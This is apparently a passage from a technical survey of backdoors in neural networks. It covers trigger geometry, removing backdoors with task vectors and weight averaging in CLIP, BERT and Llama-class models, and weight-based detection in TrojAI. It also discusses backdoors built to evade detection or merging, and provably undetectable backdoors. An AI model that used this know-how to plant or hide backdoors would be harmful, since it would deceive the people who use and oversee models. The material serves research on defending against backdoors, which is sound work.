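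Flynn and colleagues use a weaker condition that allows clean data to vary along the trigger. Their two classes have means μ and −μ and share a covariance matrix Σ. The trigger direction v must satisfy vᵀΣᵏμ → 0 for every integer k ≥ 0 as the dimension grows. A random direction meets this condition with high probability, and they argue that a small patch usually has little overlap with a class mean.

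Even then, the two tasks interact. With squared loss, the classifier's alignment with the trigger has the form aα/(b + cα²), where α is the strength of the training trigger and a, b and c are positive constants. This form accounts for the peak in attack success mentioned earlier. Clean accuracy also depends on α. A poisoned example is an image of one class with the other class's label, so with a very weak trigger it acts as a mislabelled image and conflicts with the clean task. A stronger trigger lets the classifier fit the wrong label through the trigger direction. An orthogonal trigger therefore gives the classifier a way to reduce the conflict, although the backdoor can still harm clean accuracy.

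Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, add a simple form of feature learning. Their model is

f(x) = wᵀx + (β/2)(uᵀx)² + c,

where u is a feature direction. If u is perpendicular to the trigger, training sets β to zero and the model is a linear classifier. If u aligns with the trigger, poisoning switches on the quadratic term, which then acts as a trigger detector.

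The difference is large when few examples are poisoned. If the attacker poisons a fraction π of the source class, the trigger strength needed for a given attack success rate scales as π^(−1/2) for a linear classifier and as π^(−1/4) with the learned feature. Poisoning a hundredth as many examples therefore requires a trigger 10 times as strong for the linear classifier, but only about 3 times as strong with the learned feature. On two classes of MNIST digits, with 1% poisoning and a trigger strength of 1, the attack success rate was 97% with the learned feature and 15% without it. Poisoning has no first-order effect on clean accuracy in either case.

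This directly challenges linearised theory, because a network with fixed features, as in Zhang and colleagues' approximation, can't develop the detector that makes the attack easy. Seddik and Seddik fix u in the trigger's direction to keep the mathematics exact. When they trained u as well, its overlap with the trigger was between 60% and 95% of the maximum.

Their trigger is orthogonal when μᵀΣ⁻¹v = 0, meaning that μ and v are perpendicular after the data are rescaled to have equal variance in every direction. They define its effective strength as T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v). By this formula, T is large when the trigger lies along directions in which the data vary little, but they describe it as large where the data vary more. A unit trigger has T = 2 where the variance is 0.25 and T = 0.5 where the variance is 4. Since the required strength is proportional to 1/T, it is lowest in directions of low variance,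 which agrees with Flynn and colleagues' result for linear models. The experiments used the direction of highest variance, where the formula gives the highest required strength.

### Which kinds of orthogonality imply others

The strongest of the conditions on the input is zero mean and zero variance along the trigger, because it makes both vᵀμ and Σv zero and so satisfies Flynn and colleagues' condition exactly. Their condition in turn implies ordinary perpendicularity, vᵀμ = 0. If Σ is invertible, their condition also implies μᵀΣ⁻¹v = 0, since the inverse of a matrix is a combination of its powers.

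The reverse implications fail. For example, μ = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) are perpendicular, but if the coordinates each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, the cosine between the two vectors after rescaling is −0.5. The best clean classifier uses the second coordinate to cancel noise in the first, so it responds to the trigger even before any poisoning.

None of these conditions guarantees perpendicular gradients. In the two-weight classifier, the trigger (0, 1) is perpendicular to the clean inputs, but the gradients are 135° apart because the triggered input also contains the clean one. A trigger of (0, 10) would reduce the angle to about 96°. The single poisoned example of Peinemann and colleagues avoids this problem in a linear model because it contains no clean image and its gradient is a multiple of the example.

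Perpendicular gradients don't imply perpendicular inputs or features either. Two images with identical features have perpendicular last-layer gradients if the network's errors on one involve only the cat and dog classes and its errors on the other involve only the ship and lorry classes. Perpendicular features guarantee perpendicular gradients in the last layer, but not in earlier layers.

Orthogonality and linearity are also separate properties. SIG is closer to orthogonal than BadNets in the Softplus network (72° versus 47°) but less linear (0.77 versus 0.99).

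In an earlier paper, *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022), Tang, Wang and colleagues compare the data that define the two tasks rather than gradients. Their backdoor task includes ordinary inputs with their usual labels as well as triggered inputs with the attacker's label. A function that gives each input–label pair a value between 0 and 1 has an average value on each task's data, and the distance between the tasks is the largest difference between the two averages that any such function can produce. It ranges from 0 for identical tasks to 1 for tasks with no pairs in common. They estimate it by training a network to distinguish the two sets of pairs.

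Across four datasets and six detection methods, backdoors at a greater distance were easier to detect. This broadly agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that attacks resembling the clean task are harder to defend against. But distance and angle can change independently. If a trigger works on almost any image and never occurs naturally, the distance is close to the poisoning rate, so raising the rate from 1% to 50% raises the distance from about 0.01 to about 0.5. Over the same range of poisoning rates, the patch trigger's angle changed only from 77.9° to 80.2°.

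## Adding, subtracting and averaging weights

The angle between two gradients describes a single point in weight space, but fine-tuning moves the weights away from where they started. If the backdoor accounts for a separate part of that movement, subtracting that part should remove the backdoor without affecting performance on the clean task.

### Splitting the poisoned task vector

Suppose an attacker fine-tunes pre-trained weights θ₀ on poisoned data and ends at θ_b. The task vector is the difference between the two, and the hypothesis is that it has a clean part and a trigger part:

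θ_b − θ₀ = τ_c + τ_t

The claim is about how each part of the vector affects the network's outputs. The equation alone is trivial, because we can split any vector into two parts in infinitely many ways.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call the required property weight disentanglement. They consider tasks whose inputs do not overlap, each with its own task vector multiplied by a coefficient α. On inputs from one task, the network with all the vectors added must give the same output as the network with only that task's vector. On inputs from none of the tasks, it must behave like the pre-trained network. For two tasks, their error measure is

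ξ(α₁, α₂) = D₁ + D₂

Here D₁ is the share of task 1's inputs on which θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ and θ₀ + α₁τ₁ predict different classes. D₂ is the corresponding share for task 2, with θ₀ + α₂τ₂ as the second model. The error therefore ranges from 0 to 2.

For CLIP, the disentanglement error was low near the pre-trained weights and grew once the coefficients exceeded 1. Disentanglement seems to come from pre-training. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned randomly initialised vision transformers on eight tasks, the separate networks averaged 48.5% accuracy, but adding all eight task vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as no training. So there is little reason to expect disentanglement in CIFAR-10 classifiers trained from scratch, which supply much of the other evidence about backdoor geometry.

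Backdoors do not fit the definition well, because every triggered image contains a clean one, even though the two sets of images do not overlap. The definition requires a network with its trigger vector removed to treat triggered images as the pre-trained network would. A good repair should instead let the network use what it learned from clean fine-tuning. CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-100 is about 62% before fine-tuning and 89% after. If the trigger hides little of the image, a perfectly repaired network would therefore violate the definition by classifying at least a quarter of triggered images differently from the pre-trained network.

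The two-weight classifier shows the same problem. Suppose its starting weights are (0, 0), the clean vector is (3, 0) and the trigger vector is (0, 6). Adding only the trigger vector, with a coefficient of 0.4, gives the triggered input (−1, 1) a logit of 2.4 and puts it in the attacker's class. Also adding the clean vector, with a coefficient of 1, lowers the logit to −0.6 and changes the prediction. When both coefficients are 1, the clean vector doesn't change the prediction. A claim of disentanglement therefore has to include the range of coefficients over which it holds.

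### Subtracting an estimated trigger vector

Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, tested the hypothesis on CLIP. They fine-tuned the image encoder of a ViT-B/32 model, a vision transformer, on three datasets with 3% poisoning. To estimate the trigger vector, they fine-tuned the backdoored network again on 2,000 images that all had the trigger and the attacker's label. This pushes the network further towards the backdoor, from θ_b to θ_b+t. They then stepped the opposite way:

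τ̂_t = θ_b+t − θ_b

repaired weights = θ_b − α·τ̂_t

They chose α by grid search on a validation set. The table gives their results as percentages, averaged over four seeds.

| Data and attack | Attack success before | After | Clean accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397, BadNets | 91.4 | 1.3 | 74.4 | 70.7 |
| SUN397, Blended | 99.9 | 0.0 | 74.7 | 73.4 |
| SUN397, WaNet | 99.6 | 0.0 | 74.7 | 73.3 |
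| CIFAR-100, BadNets | 100.0 | 0.0 | 88.8 | 85.6 |
| CIFAR-100, Blended | 100.0 | 0.2 | 88.7 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-100, WaNet | 99.7 | 0.0 | 88.7 | 87.6 |
| ImageNet, BadNets | 93.6 | 2.0 | 67.2 | 63.9 |
| ImageNet, Blended | 99.9 | 0.0 | 67.5 | 66.1 |
| ImageNet, WaNet | 99.9 | 0.0 | 67.6 | 65.8 |

Subtraction removed almost the whole backdoor and lowered clean accuracy by one to four points. Some other networks lost more accuracy. A ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, lost 9.5 points on SUN397 with the BadNets patch, and a transformer pre-trained without text lost about 5 points on CIFAR-100. A larger CLIP model, backdoored through image captions, lost less than a point for three of four attacks.

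Abdelraheem and colleagues also mapped the disentanglement error and found a large region where it was low. This required a clean vector, which they defined as the full task vector minus α·τ̂_t. With that definition, the clean half of the error is uninformative when both coefficients are 1, because it compares the repaired network with the backdoored one on clean images, and the accuracy figures already show that the two mostly agree.

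The other half of the error compares the backdoored network with the pre-trained network plus the trigger vector alone, on triggered images. Low error means that the trigger vector can install the backdoor in a network that was never trained on the poisoned dataset. But a vector that sent every image to the target class would also give low error, because this half uses only triggered images.

The estimated vector can remove the backdoor without resembling the displacement that poisoning caused. In the two-weight classifier, further training of (3, 6) on the triggered input (−1, 1) moves the weights along (−1, 1), because the gradient is a multiple of the input. Subtracting 1.6 times that vector gives (4.6, 4.4) and a triggered logit of −0.2, so the backdoor fails, and the clean inputs keep their labels. But the repaired model is still far from the clean model (3, 0), and the subtracted vector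 is 45° away from the true trigger vector (0, 6).

Trigger vectors also worked on networks other than the ones that produced them. Abdelraheem and colleagues took vectors from ImageNet networks and subtracted them from networks fine-tuned on other data with the same type of trigger. On CIFAR-100, where the target label was the same, attack success fell below 1% for all three attacks. On SUN397, where the target label was different, it still fell to between 1% and 5%. This suggests that part of the vector relates to recognising the trigger rather than choosing the label. The Blended vector was less specific, since subtracting it also cut clean accuracy on SUN397 from 74.8% to 62.9%.

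The estimate did not require the exact trigger either. The researchers reconstructed an approximate trigger from a ViT-B/32 backdoored through captions, and the resulting vector reduced BadNets from 84.5% to 0.3%. The approximate trigger also worked for Blended, but clean accuracy fell by almost six points, compared with one point for the real trigger.

Near θ_b, subtracting this vector resembles gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the backdoor loss. Abdelraheem and colleagues found that one or two epochs of gradient ascent could match their method, but that more epochs often destroyed clean accuracy. Their method fixes a direction and then searches only for a distance along it, which limits where the weights can move.

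### The difference between a backdoored and a clean network

A more direct way to measure the displacement is to fine-tune one network on poisoned data and another on clean data, starting from the same weights, and subtract. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, define a backdoor vector in this way:

BV = θ_backdoored − θ_clean

They then added λ·BV to the clean network and varied λ. Since λ = 1 gives the backdoored network, this traces the straight line between the two networks. Clean accuracy stayed level along the line, as expected for networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights, while attack success rose sharply. The level clean accuracy is good evidence that both networks lie in the same basin for clean error.

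A backdoor vector contains more than the backdoor, because two clean runs also end at different weights. Pawlak and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 0.56 between ordinary task vectors for CIFAR-100. If two such vectors have equal length, their endpoints are √(2 − 2 × 0.56) ≈ 0.94 times that length apart, so the difference between two clean networks can be nearly as long as a task vector. Unless the clean and poisoned runs share their sources of randomness, much of a backdoor vector could be ordinary variation between runs.

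BadNets here uses a fixed patch, while BadMerging optimises its patch against the pre-trained model. This difference affects how to interpret the reported similarities between vectors.

| Vectors compared | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet100 | TinyImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task vectors | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| BadNets backdoor vectors | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| BadMerging backdoor vectors | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
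| BadNets with BadMerging | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Two backdoor vectors with millions of entries can have a cosine of 0.5 without sharing a backdoor direction if both were made from the same backdoored network. Pawlak and colleagues make vectors this way when they combine them, subtracting each of several clean networks from a single backdoored one. Suppose each network is a common point plus its own random deviation, with all deviations perpendicular and equally long. If b is the backdoored network's deviation and c₁ and c₂ are those of two clean networks, then b − c₁ and b − c₂ have a dot product of ‖b‖² and squared lengths of 2‖b‖², so their cosine is 0.5. The same is true if b comes from another clean network. If the cosines in the table come from vectors of this kind, the BadNets figures are not evidence of a common backdoor direction, and only the BadMerging figures are higher than expected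 by chance. Repeating the calculation with a clean network in place of the backdoored one would show whether the cosines depend on the backdoor.

The transfer experiments are more informative because they measure behaviour. Adding the vector from one attack raised the success of another. The effect was strong when the attacks differed only in random seed or patch position, and weaker when they had different target classes or tasks. BadNets vectors strengthened BadMerging, but not the reverse. Cosine similarity can't explain this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions.

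The pre-trained model may be part of the explanation. BadMerging's patches already fool CLIP before anyone trains a backdoor, and they still work on merges of only clean networks. The backdoor vector then amplifies a weakness already present at θ₀, so no displacement from θ₀ accounts for the whole attack.

Pawlak and colleagues limit their conclusions to CLIP-like image classifiers. They assume that task vectors add linearly, which they attribute to a regime that large models reach through extensive pre-training. This assumption is weaker than the claim that CLIP behaves like its linear approximation. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the stronger claim by applying the sum of eight fine-tuned task vectors to the linear approximation of CLIP at θ₀. The approximation averaged 57.1% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for the real network.

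### Why one group moved from weights to features

Pawlak and colleagues also propose a defence that doesn't require knowing the trigger. The defender makes a backdoor vector with a plain white square and subtracts it from the suspect network. In a network merged from one BadMerging model and nine clean ones, this lowered attack success on ImageNet100 from 84.0% to 66.8% and accuracy by 0.4 points.

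Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, got a much worse trade-off from the same defence. They merged CLIP models fine-tuned on six different tasks, with a BadMerging backdoor in one of the models. Subtracting the generic vector left attack success at 64.2% and reduced average clean accuracy from 63.6% to 42.9%. They conclude that the parameters behind the backdoor are hard to separate from those the clean tasks need, which is their stated reason for working with features, the activations inside the network.

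This is evidence against subtracting a generic vector, but hardly evidence that no better vector exists. Abdelraheem and colleagues also attacked a merged multi-task CLIP model with BadMerging, and estimated the trigger vector from the real trigger. Subtracting that vector reduced attack success to 0.14% and lowered clean accuracy only from 74.0% to 73.5%. The two experiments used different sets of tasks, but the gap in results is so large that the choice of vector is the most likely cause.

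The move to features is also less of a break than it sounds. Zhu, Hu and colleagues still write the attacker's task vector as a clean part plus a backdoor part. They use features to train an "anti-backdoor" network, and then mix its task vector into the merged model:

θ₀ + (1 − α)·Δθ_merged + α·Δθ_anti

The repair is still an addition of weights. It left 0.5% attack success and 58.7% clean accuracy, so it too cost about five points.

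What connects features and weights in their method is an approximation called cross-task linearity. If two networks start from the same pre-trained weights, the features of their weighted average are close to the weighted average of their features. For smooth networks, Zhu, Hu and colleagues bound the deviation by

½·α(1 − α)·λ_max·‖δ‖²

where ‖δ‖ is the distance between the networks and λ_max limits how sharply the features curve along the line. The bound is largest at α = 0.5 and grows with the square of the distance, so the approximation is most reliable for networks that fine-tuning has barely separated.

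### Averaging with other networks

Averaging a backdoored network's weights with those of other networks can also remove the backdoor. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the language model BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with 20% of the training data poisoned. They tested five attacks, which inserted rare words, inserted a sentence, changed the sentence structure, substituted synonyms (LWS) or used words that already correlate with the target label (BITE). They then averaged the weights of each backdoored model with those of one, two or three clean models fine-tuned on other collections of reviews.

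The table shows the attack success rate (%) by the backdoored model's share of the average. The one-half and one-third columns are means over the three possible choices of clean partners. The last column is the rate for a clean model, which is above zero because altering a text can change any classifier's prediction.

| Attack | Share 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0 | 87.4 | 40.6 | 13.1 | 8.6 |
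| Inserted sentence | 100.0 | 65.4 | 15.7 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| Sentence structure | 95.7 | 70.2 | 39.7 | 30.1 | 16.8 |
| Synonyms (LWS) | 97.9 | 80.3 | 51.9 | 36.9 | 21.5 |
| Correlated words (BITE) | 81.5 | 58.0 | 47.3 | 42.9 | 41.4 |

Clean accuracy stayed between 90% and 92% throughout. Averaging also weakened the attacks when every model had a backdoor, provided the triggers differed. Averaging the five backdoored models equally reduced the success rate of the inserted-sentence attack to 4.0% and that of the rare-word attack to 17.3%.

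Arora and colleagues found the same with larger language models. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B for the same task, training only small added matrices, and merged the five backdoored versions with a clean one. Attack success for rare-word triggers fell to 7% and 5%. These models were still classifying short texts, so the results provide little evidence about backdoors that change what a model writes.

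Arora and colleagues explain the decline as dilution, meaning that the backdoor has less influence as more models join the average. This explanation doesn't require backdoored models to occupy a separate region of the loss landscape. If averaging weights roughly averages outputs, as cross-task linearity implies, the logit for the attacker's class on a triggered input is about α·z_back + (1 − α)·z_clean. The attack fails when this logit drops below zero, as it does along the line in the two-weight classifier. Different inputs cross zero at different values of α, so the attack's success rate falls gradually even though each input switches suddenly.

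On the same account, the outcome should depend on the two models' logits as well as the share. With equal shares and z_back = 3, the backdoor works if the clean partner's logit is −1 and fails if it is −5. In Arora and colleagues' results at a share of one half, the inserted-sentence attack succeeded 99% of the time when the clean partner was fine-tuned on IMDB reviews, 73% with Yelp reviews and 24% with Amazon reviews. Training length also mattered. A model trained on poisoned data for nine epochs kept 67% attack success when averaged with a clean model trained for only three, far more than the other combinations. Longer training generally makes a classifier more confident, which would raise z_back relative to the clean partner's logit.

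Image models show the same pattern. When Pawlak and colleagues merged one CIFAR-100 BadNets model with five clean models for the same task, scaling each task vector by 0.2, the attack succeeded 0.25% of the time. The BadMerging attack succeeded 35% of the time in that setting, but 99.9% when the five clean models came from different tasks. Clean models for the same task push triggered images towards their correct classes. Pawlak and colleagues measured cosines close to zero between task vectors from different tasks, so clean models for other tasks barely oppose the backdoor.

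Averaging also weakens ordinary skills that only one of the models has. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added eight CLIP task vectors, even the best coefficient kept only 76.5% of the accuracy that the separate models had on their own tasks. A backdoor that fades in an average is therefore behaving like any other ability that the other models lack. A backdoor's survival is no better as a guide to geometry, because attackers can design backdoors to withstand merging.

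### Editing a trigger direction out of a vision transformer

In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) first looked for the backdoor in activations, then edited the weights. A vision transformer carries information from layer to layer in vectors, one for each patch of the image and one for the whole image. For a given layer, they averaged the differences in activations between paired images with and without the trigger, then scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction r.

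They then changed every weight matrix W that writes into those vectors:

W_new = W − r·rᵀ·W

The term rᵀW is the component of the matrix's output along r, so after the edit these matrices can no longer produce output in that direction. Although r is a direction in activation space, removing it moves the network in weight space by a calculable amount.

The table gives the results as percentages for 33 networks whose attacks had worked at least 90% of the time. The last column is the share of triggered images that the edited network classified correctly.

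| Data | Attack success before | After | Clean accuracy before | After | Triggered images correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.6 | 0.3 | 95.4 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.9 | 15.9 | 78.6 | 78.0 | 51.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 99.0 | 1.3 | 70.7 | 70.4 | 56.4 |

The edit lowered attack success below 5% for every attack except Blended on CIFAR-100. It did not fully restore the correct answers on triggered images. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute this failure at least partly to the trigger distorting the image.

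The direction can also switch the backdoor on or off when applied to activations, with the weights unchanged. Adding it to the activations of clean images sent 93.7% of them to the attacker's class, but subtracting it from the activations of triggered images restored the correct class for only 53.8%.

The small loss of clean accuracy is not very impressive, because the edit removes only one of the 768 dimensions in each of these transformers' activation vectors. Removing most single directions would probably reduce clean accuracy only slightly, so removing a random direction would be a useful control. The result on attack success does not have this problem, because removing a random direction would be very unlikely to remove the backdoor.

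### Sufficient, unique and orthogonal directions

Three claims are easy to confuse: that moving the weights along some direction is enough to remove the backdoor, that only one direction does so, and that this direction is orthogonal to the directions that matter for the clean task.

There is strong evidence that a suitable direction is enough to remove a backdoor from a pre-trained vision transformer. Abdelraheem and colleagues found such directions in weights, and Karayalçin and colleagues found them in activations. Both groups removed nearly all the backdoors they tested, but they relied mainly on knowing the trigger.

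There is little evidence that only one direction in weight space removes a backdoor. Vectors from the real trigger, from a reconstructed trigger and from a network fine-tuned on another dataset all removed a BadNets backdoor from CLIP. In the two-weight classifier, the backdoor in (3, 6) fails after a large enough step along (0, −1), (1, −1) or (1, 0), and all three steps leave the clean inputs correctly classified. Breaking a backdoor only requires lowering one logit below another, and many directions do that. Not every direction is useful, though. In Zhao and colleagues' noise experiments, random changes to the weights destroyed clean accuracy long before they destroyed the backdoor.

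The useful directions might still share a component. To test this, someone could estimate the trigger vector several times from separate images and training runs, remove the part the estimates share, and check whether the remainder still disables the backdoor.

Orthogonality describes the angle between displacements. It differs from disentanglement and from the angle between gradients, which Zhang and colleagues measured. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) proves that a single property of a model is enough to produce disentanglement and also makes weight vectors orthogonal. Orthogonality is thus a visible sign of that property, and encouraging orthogonality during fine-tuning improved task arithmetic in experiments.

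But perpendicular task vectors can still interfere, as (3, 0) and (0, 6) did on a triggered input at some coefficients. Task vectors that don't interfere also need not be perpendicular. For example, a linear model could start at (0, 0), with one task's inputs along (1, 0) and the other's along (1, 1). The task vectors (1, −1) and (0, 1) each leave the other task's outputs unchanged, yet they are 135° apart.

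The method used to estimate the vectors can itself make them orthogonal. In the two-weight classifier, the full displacement is (3, 6) and the estimated trigger vector is (−1, 1). Subtracting the trigger vector at α = 1.5, the point where the backdoor stops working, leaves (4.5, 4.5), which is perpendicular to (−1, 1). Neither vector matches the clean and trigger parts that produced the model, (3, 0) and (0, 6). A fair measurement of the angle would therefore take the clean vector from a separate network that never saw the trigger, and would repeat this with several clean networks to show how much the angle varies between runs.

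## Telling backdoored from clean models by their weights

The claim that clean and backdoored networks occupy separate regions of weight space can mean two things, and either can be true without the other. One is that the loss rises along the way from a clean network to a backdoored one. The other is that some rule can classify the networks in a population as clean or backdoored from their weights.

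A rule based on weights can separate backdoored from clean models even when no loss barrier lies between them. In the two-weight classifier, if clean models lie near (3, 0) and backdoored ones near (3, 6), checking whether w₂ exceeds 3 sorts them perfectly, although clean loss stays level on the line between them. A barrier does not necessarily provide such a rule, because permuted copies of a backdoored network have a barrier between them but the same backdoor.

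### Sixty networks per attack

For each of three triggers, Zhang and colleagues trained 30 clean and 30 poisoned ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, then trained a classifier to tell them apart by their raw weights, using a method that had won a detection competition. They used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the networks is tested with a classifier trained on the other four-fifths. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Precision is the share of flagged networks that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned networks that were flagged.

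| Trigger | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blend | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| WaNet (warping) | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

They attribute the differences to linearity, but Blend has a slightly higher linearity score than the patch and was harder to detect.

With only 60 networks, the AUC estimates are imprecise. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.47 to 0.76 for WaNet and 0.74 to 0.95 for Blend. The WaNet interval includes 0.5, the AUC of random guessing, so the experiment can't show whether WaNet leaves any trace in the weights. Only results on held-out networks count as evidence, because a hyperplane in a space with millions of dimensions can separate almost any 60 points it is fitted to, however they are labelled.

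The networks also shared an architecture, a dataset and a training recipe, and each classifier was tested on the same type of trigger it had learned from. The classifiers may therefore have detected a side effect of the poisoning rather than the backdoor itself. For example, relabelling 10% of CIFAR-10 as one class raises that class's share of the labels from 10% to about 19%, which could affect the weights even if the images had no trigger. Clean networks trained on equally unbalanced labels would be a good control.

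### Larger and more varied populations

The largest tests come from TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. In each round, teams received labelled clean and backdoored networks, built a detector, and submitted it for testing on unseen networks. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes several detectors that use only a network's weights. One computes simple statistics for each layer, such as the mean, norm and largest singular values, and feeds them to a standard classifier.

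Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, used individual weights instead. Their method works on networks with the same architecture:

1. Subtract the weights of the pre-trained network from which the models were fine-tuned, if there is one, and rescale each layer's weights.
2. Keep the 25 weight tensors (the arrays that hold each layer's weights) that best distinguish clean from backdoored networks.
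3. Within those, keep the 1,000 weights that are most informative on their own.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the chosen weights.

The table gives the AUC of both methods on the rounds for which results are available.

| Round | Task | Linear classifier | Layer statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | |
| 11 | Image classification | 0.99 | |
| 12 | Malware detection | | 0.99 |
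| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 17 | Malware detection | | 0.99 |
| 18 | Malware detection | | 0.72 |

In round 13, the test networks differed from the training networks in their triggers and distribution, and the linear classifier did little better than guessing. The best competing method reached 0.93. According to Huster and colleagues, the only technique to exceed 0.8 used a form of trigger inversion, which searches for an input change that makes the network give the attacker's label. Unlike a weight classifier, trigger inversion requires running the network.

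A weight classifier can sometimes detect backdoored models whose trigger it has not seen before. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks on Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing images, with either a checkerboard trigger, a watermark or no trigger. Classifiers trained on one trigger detected the other with an AUC between 0.83 and 1.00 if they first sorted the weights by size. Round 13 may have been so much harder because it changed more than the trigger.

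An unfamiliar architecture is a bigger obstacle, because the linear classifier works only if every network has tensors of the same size. One TrojAI team tried to remove this requirement with detectors that ignore the order of both neurons and layers. The detectors' AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.98 across five rounds. On the image-classification round where the linear classifier scored 0.99, one of these detectors scored 0.68. The team suggests that ignoring the order of layers may discard too much information, and that its histograms of weights may be too coarse.

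Reese and colleagues conclude that detection methods often fail when moved from one domain to another, and that weight analysis works less well on larger networks. In one comparison that held the dataset and trigger type fixed, detection accuracy fell as model size grew. They suggest that a larger network can spread the backdoor over many small weight changes. But with larger networks, the detector also has to learn more features from the same number of examples, and the architectures differed, so size may not be the only cause.

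The number of example networks matters too. Huster and colleagues generally needed about 50. Many of their classifiers did poorly in a language round that had only about 23 for each combination of task and architecture. Adding the competition's test networks to the training set brought the average AUC to 0.77.

In all these tests, a "clean" network is one in which nobody planted a backdoor. Reese and colleagues found that such networks can still learn shortcuts that an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger. A network correctly labelled clean by its history may therefore still behave like a backdoored one.

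### Where the trace lies

Huster and colleagues found that average weight norms did not separate backdoored from clean ResNets in the image-classification round. One might expect a backdoored network to have larger weights, because it has to react strongly to a small trigger, but the norms of the two groups overlapped so much that a threshold on them was right only half the time. A classifier that used the norm of each tensor separately was right 64% of the time, so the norms do contain some information.

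Discarding the positions of the weights helped a great deal for networks trained from random weights. Huster and colleagues flattened each tensor and sorted its values, which gives the same result however the neurons are ordered. On networks from a 2022 competition whose backdoors were designed to evade detection, sorting changed the AUC as follows.

| Network and data | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|
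| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, GTSRB | 0.44 | 0.90 |

For networks fine-tuned from common pre-trained weights, sorting usually made detection slightly worse. This makes sense because fine-tuning tends to leave each neuron in its original role, so a weight's position is informative. In one comparison, sorting lowered the AUC for fine-tuned ResNets from 1.00 to 0.80, although the sorted method scored 0.99 on the competition's test networks in the same round.

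A linear rule on sorted weights does not correspond to a single hyperplane in weight space. Suppose a layer has two weights, a and b, and the rule flags a network if the larger exceeds the smaller by more than 1. The rule is linear in the sorted pair, but its boundary in the original plane is two parallel lines, b = a + 1 and a = b + 1. The flagged networks lie outside the strip between these lines, in two disconnected, mirror-image regions. High accuracy after sorting is therefore no evidence that backdoored networks form one region, or that one direction in weight space leads to all of them.

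Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, looked for signs of a backdoor in the final layer, where each class has a row of weights. The loss gradient in this layer is the product of the features and the prediction errors, so each training image adds a multiple of its features to every row, with a positive multiple only in the row for its label. An ordinary row therefore gets positive multiples only from images of its own class, while the attacker's target row also gets them from poisoned images of every other class. Since features after a ReLU are never negative, the target row should end up with an unusually high average weight.

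Their test needs no other networks for comparison. It takes the average weight of each row and computes

Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest).

If five classes have averages of −0.02, −0.01, −0.01, 0 and 0.04, then Q is 0.04/0.06, or about 0.67. Reordering the neurons does not change the averages, so the test needs no alignment.

Fields and colleagues applied it to 174 backdoored and 502 clean TrojAI networks with a range of architectures. With a threshold of 0.38, it missed 2% of the networks with patch triggers and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Photo-filter triggers were harder to detect, but the paper's text and table disagree on how much harder. The text reports a miss rate of 2% at a false-positive rate of 9%. The table reports a miss rate of 16.3% at that false-positive rate, falling to 4.7% only when the test wrongly flags 44.6% of clean networks.

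They also checked whether unbalanced labels could explain the outlier. In a traffic-sign dataset, the target row stood out whether the target class had 210 training images or 2,250, and two clean networks trained on the same unbalanced data had no notable outlier. This is some evidence that the signature comes from the backdoor rather than the imbalance. But the argument assumes a trigger that works on every class, so it gives less reason to expect a signature when the trigger works on only one.

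The signature does not seem to carry over to language models of code. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) reports no clear shift in the target class's weights in models that detect software defects. Four of these models had their pre-trained weights frozen, so poisoned training could change only the final layer, yet attack success was still above 60%. A general signature should have been easiest to see in these four. It may be absent because the argument for the signature relies on the final layer receiving non-negative features, and in many transformers those features can be negative.

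### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these detectors look for traces that particular attacks leave. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* whether an attacker could leave no trace. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the attacker's networks from honestly trained ones. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the network.

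Their most general result applies to any classifier, but only against a detector that can query the network without reading its weights. If standard digital signatures are secure, such a detector cannot find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ.

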